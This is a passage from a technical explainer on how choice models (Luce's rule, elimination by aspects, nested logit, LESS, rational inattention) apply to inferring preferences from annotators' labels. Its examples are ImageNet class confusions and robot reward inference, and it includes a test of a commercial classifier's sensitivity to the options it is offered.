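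| A2 | An annotator rightly picks it from a shortlist of two. The user assumes a choice from 1,000 classes. | −0.04 |
| A3 | A worker ticks a Norfolk terrier in the Norfolk grid. The user forgets the option of leaving it and adds 999 other classes. | −0.001 |
| B2 | An annotator who doesn't know that Norwich terriers exist calls one a Norfolk. The user assumes they rejected "Norwich". | 0.228 |
| B3 | A worker ticks a Norwich terrier in the Norfolk grid. The user makes the same mistakes as in A3. | 2.059 |

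The experiments used simulated people who demonstrated paths through a grid rather than labeling anything. Freedman and colleagues built four worlds of 20 by 20 squares, with lava on some squares. Reaching a goal in the far corner earned points, and crossing lava and taking each step also changed the score. The robot knew the value of the goal but not the weights for lava and steps. In each trial, the simulated person picked the best path from their own option set. The robot then inferred the weights twice, once assuming that set and once assuming a wrong one, and planned a path each time. Regret is the reward it earned with the right set minus the reward it earned with the wrong one. Regret can be negative because a wrong set sometimes produces a better guess.

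Freedman and colleagues ran six random pairs of option sets per class in each of the four worlds. The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong option set often made no difference to what the robot did. The high mean for B3 comes from a few trials with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. With only 24 trials and a standard deviation of 6.4, that mean has a standard error of about 1.3.

In a fifth world, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal. Real people might have this bias, because they may take "goal" to mean the end. The robot wrongly assumed that the person had also considered the best path, which avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The person's path was long and crossed lava, and the robot drew a badly wrong conclusion from it, with a regret of 0.666.

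The A1 and A2 results are exact opposites, and a theorem in the paper explains why. Suppose the person and the robot each get a random option set, the two sets are equally likely to be assigned the other way round, and the person would choose the same option from either set. The robot then sees the same choice in both arrangements, but swapping the sets swaps its right and wrong inferences. If the robot loses 3 points of reward in one arrangement, it gains 3 in the other, so the expected regret is zero. The A3 class also meets these conditions when the sets are random, and its mean regret was close to zero.

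This result should give little reassurance to people who use labeled datasets, because they tend to err by assuming that annotators chose from the full list of classes, and rarely by assuming too few options. The second condition also fails whenever an annotator doesn't know the right class, since adding that class to their options would change the answer.

Reading ImageNet's labels as choices from 1,000 classes is an A3 mistake when the search proposed the right class. It is a B3 mistake when another of the 1,000 classes was right, as happened for about 8% of validation images by Volkov and colleagues' count. For a further 3.8%, none of the classes was right and the best option was to leave the picture unselected, which this reading doesn't include among the options.

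### Concluding the opposite of the truth

The worst inferences in the B3 class occur when the person's choice is the worst of all the options the robot assumes they had. In one of the paper's examples, the person had only poor paths available and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed the person could have taken other paths, all of them shorter and with less lava, so it inferred that the person wanted long paths with plenty of lava.

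Someone who is wrong about which names an annotator considered can misread the annotator's preferences. Suppose an annotator wants to be as specific as possible but doesn't know any breeds. Asked to type a name for a Norfolk terrier, they think of "animal" and "dog" and type "dog". A user trying to learn whether the annotator prefers specific or general names assumes the choice was between "dog", "terrier" and "Norfolk terrier". "Dog" is the most general of these, so the user wrongly infers that the annotator prefers general names.

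Suppose an annotator who likes specific names has utilities of 0 for "animal", 1 for "dog", 2 for "terrier" and 3 for "Norfolk terrier", and one who likes general names has the negatives of these utilities. Take β = 1, and suppose the user initially considers the two preferences equally likely. If the options are "animal" and "dog", an annotator who likes specific names types "dog" with probability 0.73, and one who likes general names does so with probability 0.27. A user who sees the label "dog" and knows the options should therefore assign 73% to a preference for specific names. If the user wrongly assumes that the options were "dog", "terrier" and "Norfolk terrier", the two probabilities become 0.09 and 0.67, and the user assigns only 12% to a preference for specific names, even though that is the annotator's true preference.

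| Options the user assumes | Probability assigned to the true goal |
|---|---|
| animal, dog (correct) | 0.73 |
| dog, terrier, Norfolk terrier | 0.12 |
| animal, dog, terrier, Norfolk terrier | 0.27 |
| animal, dog, terrier | 0.50 |
| dog | 0.50 |

This kind of reversal is unlikely for ImageNet's classes. A worker who labels a Norwich terrier as a Norfolk terrier has still picked a class that fits the image far better than "soccer ball" or "school bus". If a user assumes that the worker chose among all 1,000 classes, most of those classes fit worse than the label. Reversal is more likely with short lists, where every other option the user assumes was shown may fit better than the annotator's label.

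### Assuming too many options or too few

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large option set, because this makes A2 mistakes more likely and B3 mistakes less likely. In the table, adding "animal" to the wrong three options helps, but the user still favors the wrong goal.

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, give the opposite advice. In their example, someone steering a robot arm with a joystick wants it to carry a cup of coffee upright, but is too clumsy to spill less than three-quarters of the coffee. A robot that assumes they could have made any movement concludes that they wanted to spill it. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that in the worst case, a robot that assumes too many options becomes certain of the wrong goal, while one that assumes too few learns nothing. The last row of the table shows the second outcome, where "dog" was the only option and the user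 learns nothing from the label.

The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Freedman and colleagues prefer a large set of options to one that only partly overlaps with the true set, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey prefer a set that contains only options the person really had. The gridworld results are consistent with both. Assuming too few options gave a mean regret of 0.04, while assuming too many gave −0.04 if the person had the best option and 0.228 if they did not. For annotators who may not know the right class, the smaller set looks safer, as long as it contains only classes they really considered.

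The papers disagree about confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that assuming too few options makes a robot less certain than it should be, but the robots in the gridworlds tended to become too certain. The proof assumes that people always choose the best option available to them, and its conclusion can fail when choices are noisy. Adding "terrier" to the correct options in the table lowers the user's confidence from 0.73 to 0.50, so if an annotator had considered all three names, leaving out "terrier" would make the user too confident.

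*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) offers a reason to include any answer that annotators might give. It studies how far an inferred reward function can be from the true one when the model of the person is slightly wrong. In contrived cases, the error has no useful limit. But if the probabilities of people's choices change smoothly enough with the reward function, the expected error is at most proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the assumed probabilities match the real ones. This divergence is infinite if the model assigns zero probability to an answer that people sometimes give, such as leaving a picture unselected. Including answers that people never give does not make it infinite. In the table, the divergence is about 2.1 for a user who assumes all four names.

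Leaving out options does less harm if the analyst also leaves out the answers that used them. If IIA holds, an analyst can estimate the odds between "Norfolk terrier" and "soccer ball" from the annotators who chose one of those two, even if "Norwich terrier" was also on the list. The economist Daniel McFadden used this property in 1978 to estimate choice models from a sample of the options. But as *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"* (2022) points out, his method generally needs a correction for how the sample was picked. For example, an analyst who always keeps the chosen label and adds only its closest alternatives has to correct for that selection.

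We can guess which labels an annotator considers from the ones they have used before, but that list is probably incomplete. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if someone has two options with rewards 0 and 1, and β is 5, the chance that they choose the worse one at least once in 50 attempts is at most 29%. Similarly, an annotator may know the name "Norwich terrier" but rarely have reason to use it.

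An incomplete set can still be good enough for estimating utilities. Guevara (2026), in *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set*, proves that the estimates converge on the true values if people follow the softmax formula and their choice probabilities are the same on every occasion. A commuter who takes the same trip each morning might nearly meet these conditions, but an annotator does not, because each new photograph changes which labels are likely. Shortlists of five or six names are more practical for labelling, since an annotator will probably consider every name.

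## Similar and duplicate classes

Two names on a short list of labels may mean the same thing, as several pairs in ImageNet do. Luce's rule treats them as separate options and gives each its own share of the choices. Annotators may instead treat them as one option with two names, and then independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) fails even if they consider every name on the list.

### ImageNet's near-duplicates

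WordNet defines a laptop as "a portable computer small enough to use in your lap" and a notebook as "a small compact portable computer". ImageNet has a class for each, but Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that almost any picture of one fits both definitions. The classes "maillot" and "maillot, tank suit" share a name but have different definitions, the first being tights for dancers or gymnasts and the second a woman's one-piece bathing suit. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but ImageNet's pictures for that class show sunglasses, which also have their own class.

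Annotators could do little about overlapping classes. Tsipras and colleagues found that the names shown for the two maillot classes overlapped, as did the Wikipedia links for laptops and notebooks. For several pairs of classes, workers regularly accepted both names for the same image. On some of these pairs, no classifier they tested could tell the two classes apart much better than chance.

People who clean up ImageNet usually treat such pairs as one class. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) accepts either name for laptops and notebooks, for the two maillots and for the two kinds of sunglasses. It also accepts "Eskimo dog" for a Siberian husky, but "Siberian husky" may be wrong for an Eskimo dog. In a later paper, Kisel and colleagues also count either name as correct when two classes are equivalent. *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset by Model Consensus* (2021) proposes 42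 mergers, some of which would combine objects that people can easily tell apart, such as academic gowns and mortarboards.

### What a duplicate does to votes and utilities

Suppose annotators have to name the main object in a photograph of a laptop beside an equally prominent coffee mug. Half answer "coffee mug" and half answer "laptop computer". The requester then adds "notebook computer" to the list of names. If this name fits as well as "laptop computer", Luce's rule gives each of the three names a third of the votes. The computer's share rises from a half to two-thirds, although the picture has not changed. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this problem in a 1960 review of Luce's book, and transport researchers know it as the red bus/blue bus problem.

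A theory called elimination by aspects predicts that annotators first choose between the mug and the computer, and then between the computer's two names. The mug keeps its probability of one half, and each computer name gets a quarter. The last row of the table gives the chance that "coffee mug" receives the most votes from nine annotators, with ties broken at random.

| | Two names | Three names, Luce's rule | Three names, elimination by aspects |
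|---|---|---|---|
| coffee mug | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| laptop computer | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| notebook computer | not shown | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| "coffee mug" wins the vote | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.71 |

If annotators eliminate by aspects, the mug usually wins because the votes for the computer are split. Collecting more votes makes this worse. With 51 annotators, the average number per picture in CIFAR-10H, the mug would win about 97% of the time.

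The requester could add up the votes for the two computer names afterwards. This brings the computer's share back to one-half if annotators treat the names as one option. If they follow Luce's rule, the share is two-thirds, because the second name gives the computer an extra chance of being chosen. Merging the classes before annotators see the list avoids both problems. ImageNet's original labeling did not split votes this way, since each worker judged one class at a time.

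Tsipras and colleagues partly allowed for divided votes in the CLASSIFY task. One annotator might mark "Scotch terrier" and "soccer ball" while another marks "toy terrier" and "soccer ball". The team looked for a way to group labels into objects that kept apart any two labels an annotator had marked as different objects. In this example, the two terrier names go together and the ball is separate, so the second name for the dog does not count as a second object. However, annotators also voted on the main label, and two names for the same object could still divide that vote.

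A duplicate also distorts the utilities that an analyst infers. Suppose 50% of annotators answer "coffee mug", 25% answer "laptop computer" and 25% answer with its duplicate, and the analyst fits Luce's rule with β = 1. Annotators chose "coffee mug" twice as often as "laptop computer", so the analyst infers that its utility is higher by log 2, or 0.69. The true difference is zero, since the same annotators were evenly divided when the list had only those two names. If the analyst used the inferred utilities to predict answers to that original list, they would predict 67% for "coffee mug" instead of 50%.

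Luce's rule can also give some votes too much weight as evidence. Suppose a user wants to know which object annotators find more prominent and compares two hypotheses. Under the first, both computer names have utility 1 and the mug has utility 0. Under the second, both computer names have utility 0 and the mug has utility 1. With only two names on the list and β = 1, a vote for either object favors the matching hypothesis by 2.72 to 1. With the duplicate on the list, Luce's rule changes this ratio to 1.99 to 1 for a "laptop computer" vote and 3.71 to 1 for a "coffee mug" vote. Ten votes, five for each object, would then favor the mug hypothesis by 22 to 1.

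*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in robots that learn from people's movements. A robot that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice learns too little from a path that resembles many other good paths, and too much from one that resembles few.

### Models that allow for similarity

The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed elimination by aspects in 1972. It describes each option as a set of features, or aspects, each with a positive weight. The chooser picks an aspect with probability proportional to its weight, drops every option that lacks it, and repeats the process with the options that remain. Let w(a) be the weight of aspect a, and let S_a be the options in S that have it. Then

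P(y | S) = (sum of w(a) P(y | S_a) over the aspects a of y) / (sum of w(a) over all aspects in S)

Both sums leave out aspects that every option in S has, since these cannot narrow the choice. If nothing distinguishes the remaining options, the chooser picks one at random.

In the example, suppose the mug has one aspect of weight 1 and the two computer names share another of weight 1. The annotator picks the mug's aspect half the time and answers "coffee mug". The two computer names split the other half equally, so each gets a quarter. If the names share nothing and each has its own aspect of weight 1, the choices follow Luce's rule and each option gets a third. Near-duplicates fall between these two cases. If each computer name has its own aspect of weight 0.2 and they share one of weight 0.8, the weights add up to 2.2 and the mug's share is 1/2.2, or 0.45.

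Nested logit, which economists developed to predict travel and housing choices, stays closer to softmax. It sorts the options into groups called nests and gives each nest N a strength

G(N) = (sum of exp(β u(z, x) / τ) over all z in N)^τ

The probability of choosing option y from nest N is then

P(y | x, S) = G(N) / (sum of G over all nests) × exp(β u(y, x) / τ) / (sum of exp(β u(z, x) / τ) over all z in N)

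The parameter τ is above 0 and at most 1. At τ = 1 the formula is ordinary softmax, and as τ approaches 0, two equally good options in a nest count as one. If every option has a utility of zero and τ = 0.5, the nest of computer names has a strength of √2, or about 1.41, and the mug has a strength of 1, so the mug's share is 1/(1 + 1.41), or about 0.41.

Softmax follows from independent Gumbel errors, but in nested logit the errors within a nest have a correlation of 1 − τ². An annotator who briefly overrates the computer's prominence will tend to overrate it under both names, so the second name adds little to the probability that the annotator chooses the computer.

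The attribute rule, introduced by the economist Faruk Gul and colleagues, also has the chooser pick an attribute first. In the version that Bobu and colleagues present, the chooser then picks among the options with that attribute:

P(y | S) = sum over the attributes a of y of [w(a) / (sum of w over all attributes in S)] × [s(a, y) / (sum of s(a, z) over all z in S)]

Here s(a, y) is how strongly option y has attribute a, usually 0 or 1. The attribute rule gives the same answers as elimination by aspects when the two computer names are equally good, but not when annotators prefer one of them. Suppose the names share an attribute of weight 0.8, and each also has its own attribute, with weight 0.3 for "laptop computer" and 0.1 for "notebook computer". Under elimination by aspects, an annotator who has settled on the computer then compares the names, and "laptop computer" gets 0.41 of all choices.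 Under the attribute rule, an annotator who picks the shared attribute chooses between the names at random, and "laptop computer" gets 0.32.

Bobu and colleagues wanted a rule for robot movements, which vary continuously and rarely match exactly. Their model, LESS, divides each option's strength by its total similarity to all the options, including itself. For a finite list of labels, this becomes

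P(y | x, S) is proportional to exp(β u(y, x)) / (sum of s(y, z) over all z in S)

The similarity s(y, z) is 1 for identical options and falls toward 0 as their features become less alike. In Luce's 1963 model, an answer became more likely as the similarity between its class and the picture increased, whereas LESS makes two possible answers less likely the more similar they are to each other. If the two computer names have a similarity of 0.5, LESS divides the strength of each by 1.5, and the mug's share is 0.43.

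All four models give 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 for exact duplicates. The table shows their predictions for the near-duplicates in the examples.

| Model | Assumed similarity of the computer names | coffee mug | laptop computer | notebook computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luce's rule | none | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Elimination by aspects | 80% of each name's weight is shared | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Nested logit | τ = 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
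| Attribute rule | 80% of each name's weight is shared | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| LESS | s = 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Nested logit and LESS differ in how they treat similar options that nobody wants. Suppose the list contains "coffee mug", "laptop computer" and "desktop computer", and "desktop computer" is so obviously wrong that no annotator picks it. In nested logit, it adds almost nothing to its nest, so the other two names keep half the votes each. In LESS, a similarity of 0.5 between the two computer names still divides the strength of "laptop computer" by 1.5, which raises the mug's share to 0.60. This increase seems implausible for annotators who can dismiss the wrong name at a glance.

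An analyst also has to decide which classes resemble each other. Votes from a single list aren't enough for this, because Luce's rule can fit any one set of vote shares. To tell whether the mug has a higher utility or the computer's votes are split between its names, the analyst needs votes from a second list with the duplicate removed.

### Paths around an obstacle

Bobu and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in which participants chose paths on a grid instead of labels. They recruited 80 people on Mechanical Turk and excluded three who failed an attention check. One group saw two equally long paths around an obstacle, one to the left and one to the right, plus a worse path straight through it that served as the check. In this group, 47.5% chose the left path. The other group, of 37 people, saw two extra paths on the right, with the same length and number of turns as the first path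 on the right.

The first group's answers give odds of 0.475 to 0.525, or 0.905 to 1, for the left path over a path on the right. Luce's rule therefore predicts that the left path's share among four good paths will be 0.905 / (0.905 + 3), or 23%. LESS predicts that the share will stay at 47.5% when it treats the three paths on the right as exact duplicates. The actual share was 41%.

This is much closer to the LESS prediction, and only the difference from the Boltzmann prediction was statistically significant. But the evidence is thin. With 37 people, the observed share has a standard error of 8 percentage points. The test also treated the 47.5% as exact, although it came from only about 40 people, and allowing for its sampling error makes the result borderline. The observed share would also fit LESS if the paths on the right had a similarity of about 0.65 instead of 1. Neither model predicted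 that people would prefer one of those three paths to the other two.

A better model of choice should also help an observer infer what people want, but only if people follow it. Bobu and colleagues simulated people who chose by LESS and people who chose by the Boltzmann formula. Inference of the true goals with each model was more reliable when the simulated people followed that model. An analyst who applies LESS to annotators who follow Luce's rule would therefore add errors.

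### Similar options in visual judgements

Experiments on choice have found that a new option can affect similar options in opposite ways. In the similarity effect, which elimination by aspects predicts, the new option takes choices mainly from the ones it resembles. In the attraction effect, a new option that is clearly worse than one existing option, but not clearly worse than another, makes the first existing option more popular. For example, adding "desktop computer" to the list might draw attention to how well "laptop computer" fits the picture, so that some labelers who would have chosen "coffee mug" choose "laptop computer" instead.

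Softmax, elimination by aspects and nested logit cannot produce an attraction effect, because in all three an added option can only reduce the other options' shares. In LESS, an added option can raise another option's share, but the gain goes to options that don't resemble the added one.

It is unclear how well the attraction effect carries over to simple visual judgements. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* discusses two earlier studies, one with rectangles and one with bars, that reported the reverse effect, in which an inferior option made a similar but better option less popular. When the paper's own participants compared rectangles two at a time, they showed only weak signs of seeing the inferior one as worse than one rival but not the other. The paper therefore argues that rectangles should produce little or no attraction, not a reversal. It also questions the bar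 result because the original analysis averaged over several changes made at once.

*Attraction to similar options* reports a different link between the attraction effect and perception. In two identical experiments, people who more readily saw nearby items as a group also showed a stronger effect, but they showed it when choosing by value, not when classifying what they saw.

None of these studies asked people to name what a picture shows. The ImageNet relabelling projects did not add a duplicate class to some lists and leave it off others to test whether it changes annotators' answers. Tsipras and colleagues compared two task formats instead.

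The experiment would be easy to run. One group of annotators would choose between "coffee mug" and "laptop computer", and a second group would also have the option "notebook computer". If the first group splits evenly, about 140 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the mug's share from a half to a third. Using several photographs would reduce the number of people needed per photograph.

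### A commercial text classifier

Requesters increasingly have machines label their data, and a machine can answer the same question with many different lists of options. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested Jev, a commercial classifier that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They preregistered their hypotheses, test items and analysis code. The results concern labels from one version of one model and don't show how people choose.

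The texts were 2,000 requests to banks and digital assistants and 500 news items, each with a correct label. For each text, Rajput and colleagues first gave Jev the full list of labels and picked the wrong label with the highest average probability. They called the correct label A and this rival B. They then asked Jev to choose between A and B, and asked again after adding a third option. The third option was an unrelated topic, a random label from the same dataset, a label similar to A, a label similar to B, or a paraphrase of B. They varied the order of the options to separate the effect of adding an option from the effect of its position. Their main analysis covered the 647 texts for which both A and B had received a probability of at least 0.05.

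To test IIA, Rajput and colleagues measured changes in the natural logarithm of the odds of A against B, in nats. Jev can give different answers to identical questions, so they also repeated the questions and subtracted this random variation. On the banking and assistant requests, one added option shifted the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.52 nats on average, ignoring direction, which multiplies or divides the odds by 1.2 to 1.7. Even an unrelated topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability shifted the log-odds by at least 0.20 nats.

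Such a small share rules out the explanation that the new option just took probability from one of the others. The results fit a model that scores each option based partly on the other options in the list, although Rajput and colleagues did not examine how Jev works internally. They also tested a smaller model, Kev-4B, which scores every option separately and then divides by the total, as Luce's rule does. Its odds moved by only 0.01 to 0.03 nats.

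Adding an option similar to B shifted the odds toward A by 0.10 nats, which is consistent with the similarity effect but not the attraction effect. Adding an option similar to A had no detectable effect. LESS predicts a shift toward B in the second case, so it explains only the first result.

The duplicate was the paraphrase of B. The table shows the average probabilities for the 547 banking and assistant requests in this test and lists the paraphrase last. The two columns of predictions are calculated from the probabilities Jev gave before the paraphrase was added.

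| Option | Before | After, observed | After, Luce's rule | After, elimination by aspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, A | 0.656 | 0.640 | 0.488 | 0.656 |
| Wrong label, B | 0.344 | 0.236 | 0.256 | 0.172 |
| Paraphrase of B | not shown | 0.124 | 0.256 | 0.172 |

The correct label kept almost all its probability, as elimination by aspects predicts. But the paraphrase received only about a third of the probability that went to the two wrong labels, rather than the half that elimination by aspects predicts. The log odds of A against B rose by 0.37 nats, roughly midway between the 0 predicted by Luce's rule and the 0.69 predicted by elimination by aspects. The paraphrases were written by a language model and were not exact duplicates, so some may have described the wrong class less well than its original name did.

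Longer lists caused larger shifts. With 255 options, most of them unrelated to the text, the average shift was about 1 nat, enough to change a probability of 0.70 to 0.46 or 0.86. A requester who keeps only labels above a certain probability would therefore need a new threshold whenever the list changes.

Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option almost removed the problem. The ratio between the "yes" probabilities for A and B changed by at most 0.02 nats, whatever other options Rajput and colleagues included. But choosing the option with the highest "yes" probability was 8.7 percentage points less accurate overall than having Jev choose from a list. With 128 options, this method gave the correct label for 69% of texts, compared with 85% for the list. Rajput and colleagues recommend using the list to pick a label, after removing near-duplicates, and the separate questions to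 get scores that can be compared across lists.

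## Limited effort and attention

Looking closely at a picture takes time, and annotators decide how closely to look. The workers Tsipras and colleagues hired earned about 0.4 cents per picture. At that rate, a worker may not bother to open the Wikipedia page and learn how a Lhasa apso differs from a Shih-Tzu.

The softmax formula can represent limited effort only through the rationality parameter β. An annotator who hurries gets a lower β, which predicts more errors on every class. Rational inattention, an economic theory, instead predicts that people who save effort lose accuracy mainly on the classes they don't expect to see.

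### Paying for information

Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, model a person who can spend effort to learn more about the options before choosing. This person decides how large a shortfall from the best option to accept, whereas Jeon and colleagues derived softmax by fixing that shortfall.

Each nat of information carries a penalty of λ, and the amount of information is the drop in entropy. Suppose an annotator thinks a dog is equally likely to be either of two breeds. The entropy is log 2, or 0.69 nats, and becoming certain removes all of it. If λ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.35 for becoming certain but only 0.16 for becoming 88% sure. If a right answer is worth 1, going from 88% to certainty adds 0.12 to the expected payoff and 0.18 to the penalty, so the annotator should stop at 88%. Matějka and McKay justify this form of penalty by imagining that people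 learn through yes-or-no questions, such as whether the dog's ears stand up. If every question carries the same penalty, the expected penalty is proportional to the entropy removed.

Let g(x) be how often image x turns up, and let Q(y) be the overall share of answers that are y, which is the sum of g(x) P(y | x) over all images. Learning something that doesn't change the answer is a waste, so the best plan leads to only one state of belief for each answer. The answers alone then determine how much information the annotator buys:

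information = sum of g(x) P(y | x) log(P(y | x) / Q(y)) over all x and y

This is zero for someone who answers in the same proportions whatever the image shows. The annotator chooses the probabilities P(y | x) to maximize the average utility minus λ times the information, and for each image the probabilities must add up to one. Give this constraint the multiplier g(x) μ(x). Setting the derivative with respect to P(y | x) to zero and dividing by g(x) gives

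u(y, x) − λ log(P(y | x) / Q(y)) − μ(x) = 0

Solving for P(y | x) and making the probabilities add up to one gives

P(y | x) = Q(y) exp(u(y, x)/λ) / (sum of Q(z) exp(u(z, x)/λ) over all z in S)

This is softmax with β = 1/λ, except that each option also has a weight equal to its overall share of the answers. If all the shares are equal, the weights cancel, leaving ordinary softmax. Matějka and McKay show that the shares are equal when the person has no reason to distinguish between the options before looking. A single β could therefore describe limited effort in CIFAR-10H, where each worker saw 20 pictures from each of the ten classes.

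### One common class and one rare class

The shares Q(y) depend on the annotator's plan, so they have to agree with the probabilities that the formula produces. Averaging the formula over all images and dividing by Q(y) gives a condition for every answer that the annotator ever uses:

sum over x of [g(x) exp(u(y, x)/λ) / (sum of Q(z) exp(u(z, x)/λ) over all z in S)] = 1

Suppose 80% of the pictures show Scotch terriers and 20% show Lhasa apsos. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and λ = 0.5, so exp(1/λ) = 7.39. Let q be the overall share of "Scotch terrier" answers. The denominator is 7.39q + (1 − q) for a picture of a Scotch terrier and q + 7.39(1 − q) for a Lhasa apso. The conditions for the two answers hold only if these denominators have the ratio 80 to 20. They add up to 8.39, so the denominator for Scotch terriers is 6.71 and q is 0.894. The annotator names Scotch terriers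 correctly with probability 7.39 × 0.894 / 6.71, or about 0.98, and Lhasa apsos with probability 7.39 × 0.106 / 1.68, or about 0.47.

Ordinary softmax with β = 2 gives 0.88 for both breeds. Overall accuracy is 88% in both models, so a requester who measures only overall accuracy can't tell the models apart.

The annotator in this example looks until they are 88% sure of an answer. They start out 80% sure that a given dog is a Scotch terrier, so they need little evidence to say so and much more to say "Lhasa apso". If more than 88.1% of the pictures show Scotch terriers, they are sure enough without looking and answer "Scotch terrier" every time.

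| Share of pictures in the common class | Common class named correctly | Rare class named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 70% | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| 85% | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Raising the pay for a right answer has the same effect as making information easier to get. If a right answer pays 2 instead of 1, the annotator in the 80% case labels 93% of the Lhasa apsos correctly. If it pays 0.5, they label every dog a Scotch terrier.

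A label from this annotator depends on what the picture shows, how common the class was, and how well the task paid. Someone who didn't know this might conclude that the annotator likes the name "Scotch terrier". Luce's 1963 model would fit the answers exactly, with Q(y) as the bias toward each name and exp(−1/λ), or 0.135, as the similarity between the breeds. But the model assumes that rewards don't affect similarity, and here higher pay lowers it. This may be one reason the fitted distances between tones grew when Kornbrot's listeners had payoffs to consider.

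The example also applies to the CONTAINS task. Only about 10% of the pictures from an image search match the query, according to a figure that Deng and colleagues cite. A worker with λ = 0.5 who faced that mix, and for whom missing a match was as bad as ticking a wrong picture, would leave every grid blank. The workers did tick pictures, so either looking took less effort, relative to the stakes, than λ = 0.5 implies, or they thought a miss was worse than a wrong tick. The control images also gave them a reason not to leave a grid blank.

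### How far to trust the theory

Rational inattention handles duplicate classes better than Luce's rule. Matějka and McKay prove that a rationally inattentive person who knows two options are equivalent treats them as one. If an annotator knows that "laptop computer" and "notebook computer" mean the same thing, adding the second name to the list does not change how often the annotator chooses "coffee mug".

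Adding an option can also make an existing one more popular by giving the annotator a reason to look. Suppose a tenth of the dogs in a batch are pugs and λ = 0.5. The answer "pug" pays 1 if right and nothing if wrong, while "not sure" always pays 0.5. At first, the annotator answers "not sure" every time. The requester then adds "not a pug", which pays 5 if right and costs 5 if wrong. Looking is now worthwhile, and an annotator who sees a pug will answer "pug". The share of "pug" answers rises from zero to about 10%. Softmax with fixed utilities can't produce this increase.

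The entropy cost is a flawed description of looking at pictures because it depends only on probabilities and ignores how similar the categories look. It assigns the same cost to telling a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier as to telling a terrier from a soccer ball, provided the two possibilities are equally likely in each case. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that other information costs lead to other models of choice. The softmax form comes from measuring cost by entropy, so the choices of people who economize on attention need not follow it.

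*Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2021) uses a test that doesn't assume an entropy cost. The test requires choices made with several different utility functions but the same cost of information. The choices fail if the chooser could have gained by consistently replacing one answer with another, or by swapping ways of looking between situations. For example, annotators who looked closely at badly paid pictures and carelessly at well-paid ones would fail, because the reverse would have earned more for the same effort. Choices that pass are compatible with a whole set of utilities and costs. The 200 neural networks in the paper passed, but that is little evidence about whether people would.

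### Careless answers among careful ones

Some annotators may look closely at most pictures and not at all at the rest. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, use a model of this kind for people who compare two outputs of a language model. The annotator judges a share η of the comparisons carefully and tosses a coin for the others. With K classes to choose from, the same idea gives

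P(y | x) = η × P_careful(y | x) + (1 − η)/K

where P_careful can be a softmax choice.

Labels on very easy pictures can help distinguish an annotator who sometimes picks at random from one who has a low β on every picture. The table compares an annotator who has β = 1 on every picture with one who has β = 2 on 80% of pictures and picks at random on the rest. Both choose between two classes, and the gap is the utility of the right answer minus that of the wrong one.

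| Utility gap | Error rate, β = 1 throughout | Error rate, 20% careless |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.10 |

At a gap of 2, the annotators are hard to tell apart. As the pictures get easier, the first annotator's errors almost disappear, while the second still gets one in ten wrong.

This test assumes that the utility gap can keep growing, but the gap can't exceed 1 if utility is the annotator's belief that an answer is right. With two classes and β = 2.2, a softmax annotator who is certain of the answer still gets 10% of pictures wrong, the same as the careless annotator. Harder pictures distinguish the two. When the softmax annotator's belief in the better answer falls to 0.75, they choose the other answer 25% of the time. An annotator who is careless on 20% of pictures and otherwise always picks the likelier class still chooses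 the less likely one only 10% of the time.

Attention checks also usually use obvious pictures, but a few of them won't catch many workers who click at random only some of the time. A CIFAR-10H worker who clicked at random on a fifth of all pictures would get each of the ten checks right with probability 0.82, and would have about a 74% chance of reaching the required 75% accuracy.

Someone who is careless a fifth of the time has only a 4% chance of answering 30 obvious two-choice questions without a mistake. Questions on which careful people are evenly divided don't help identify careless ones, because careful answers also look like coin tosses. Liu and colleagues calculated how many answers an expert would need to check to identify careless annotators in four datasets of preferences. Three contained many close calls and needed roughly 100 to 500 answers per annotator, even on the optimistic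 assumption that the expert knows how people's preferences divide on each comparison. The fourth contained mostly clear preferences and needed far fewer.

Liu and colleagues propose asking annotators some questions twice instead. In their model, careless answers agree half the time and careful ones agree with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ allows for people who change their minds. The overall chance of agreement is 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2. With η = 0.8 and δ = 0.1 it is 0.86, compared with 0.95 for someone who is always careful. But η = 0.9 and δ = 0.2 also give 0.86, so repeated questions can't distinguish carelessness from real changes of mind unless δ is known. Repeated questions also fail to detect annotators who save effort in a consistent way, such as by calling every dog a Scotch terrier, because their answers always agree.

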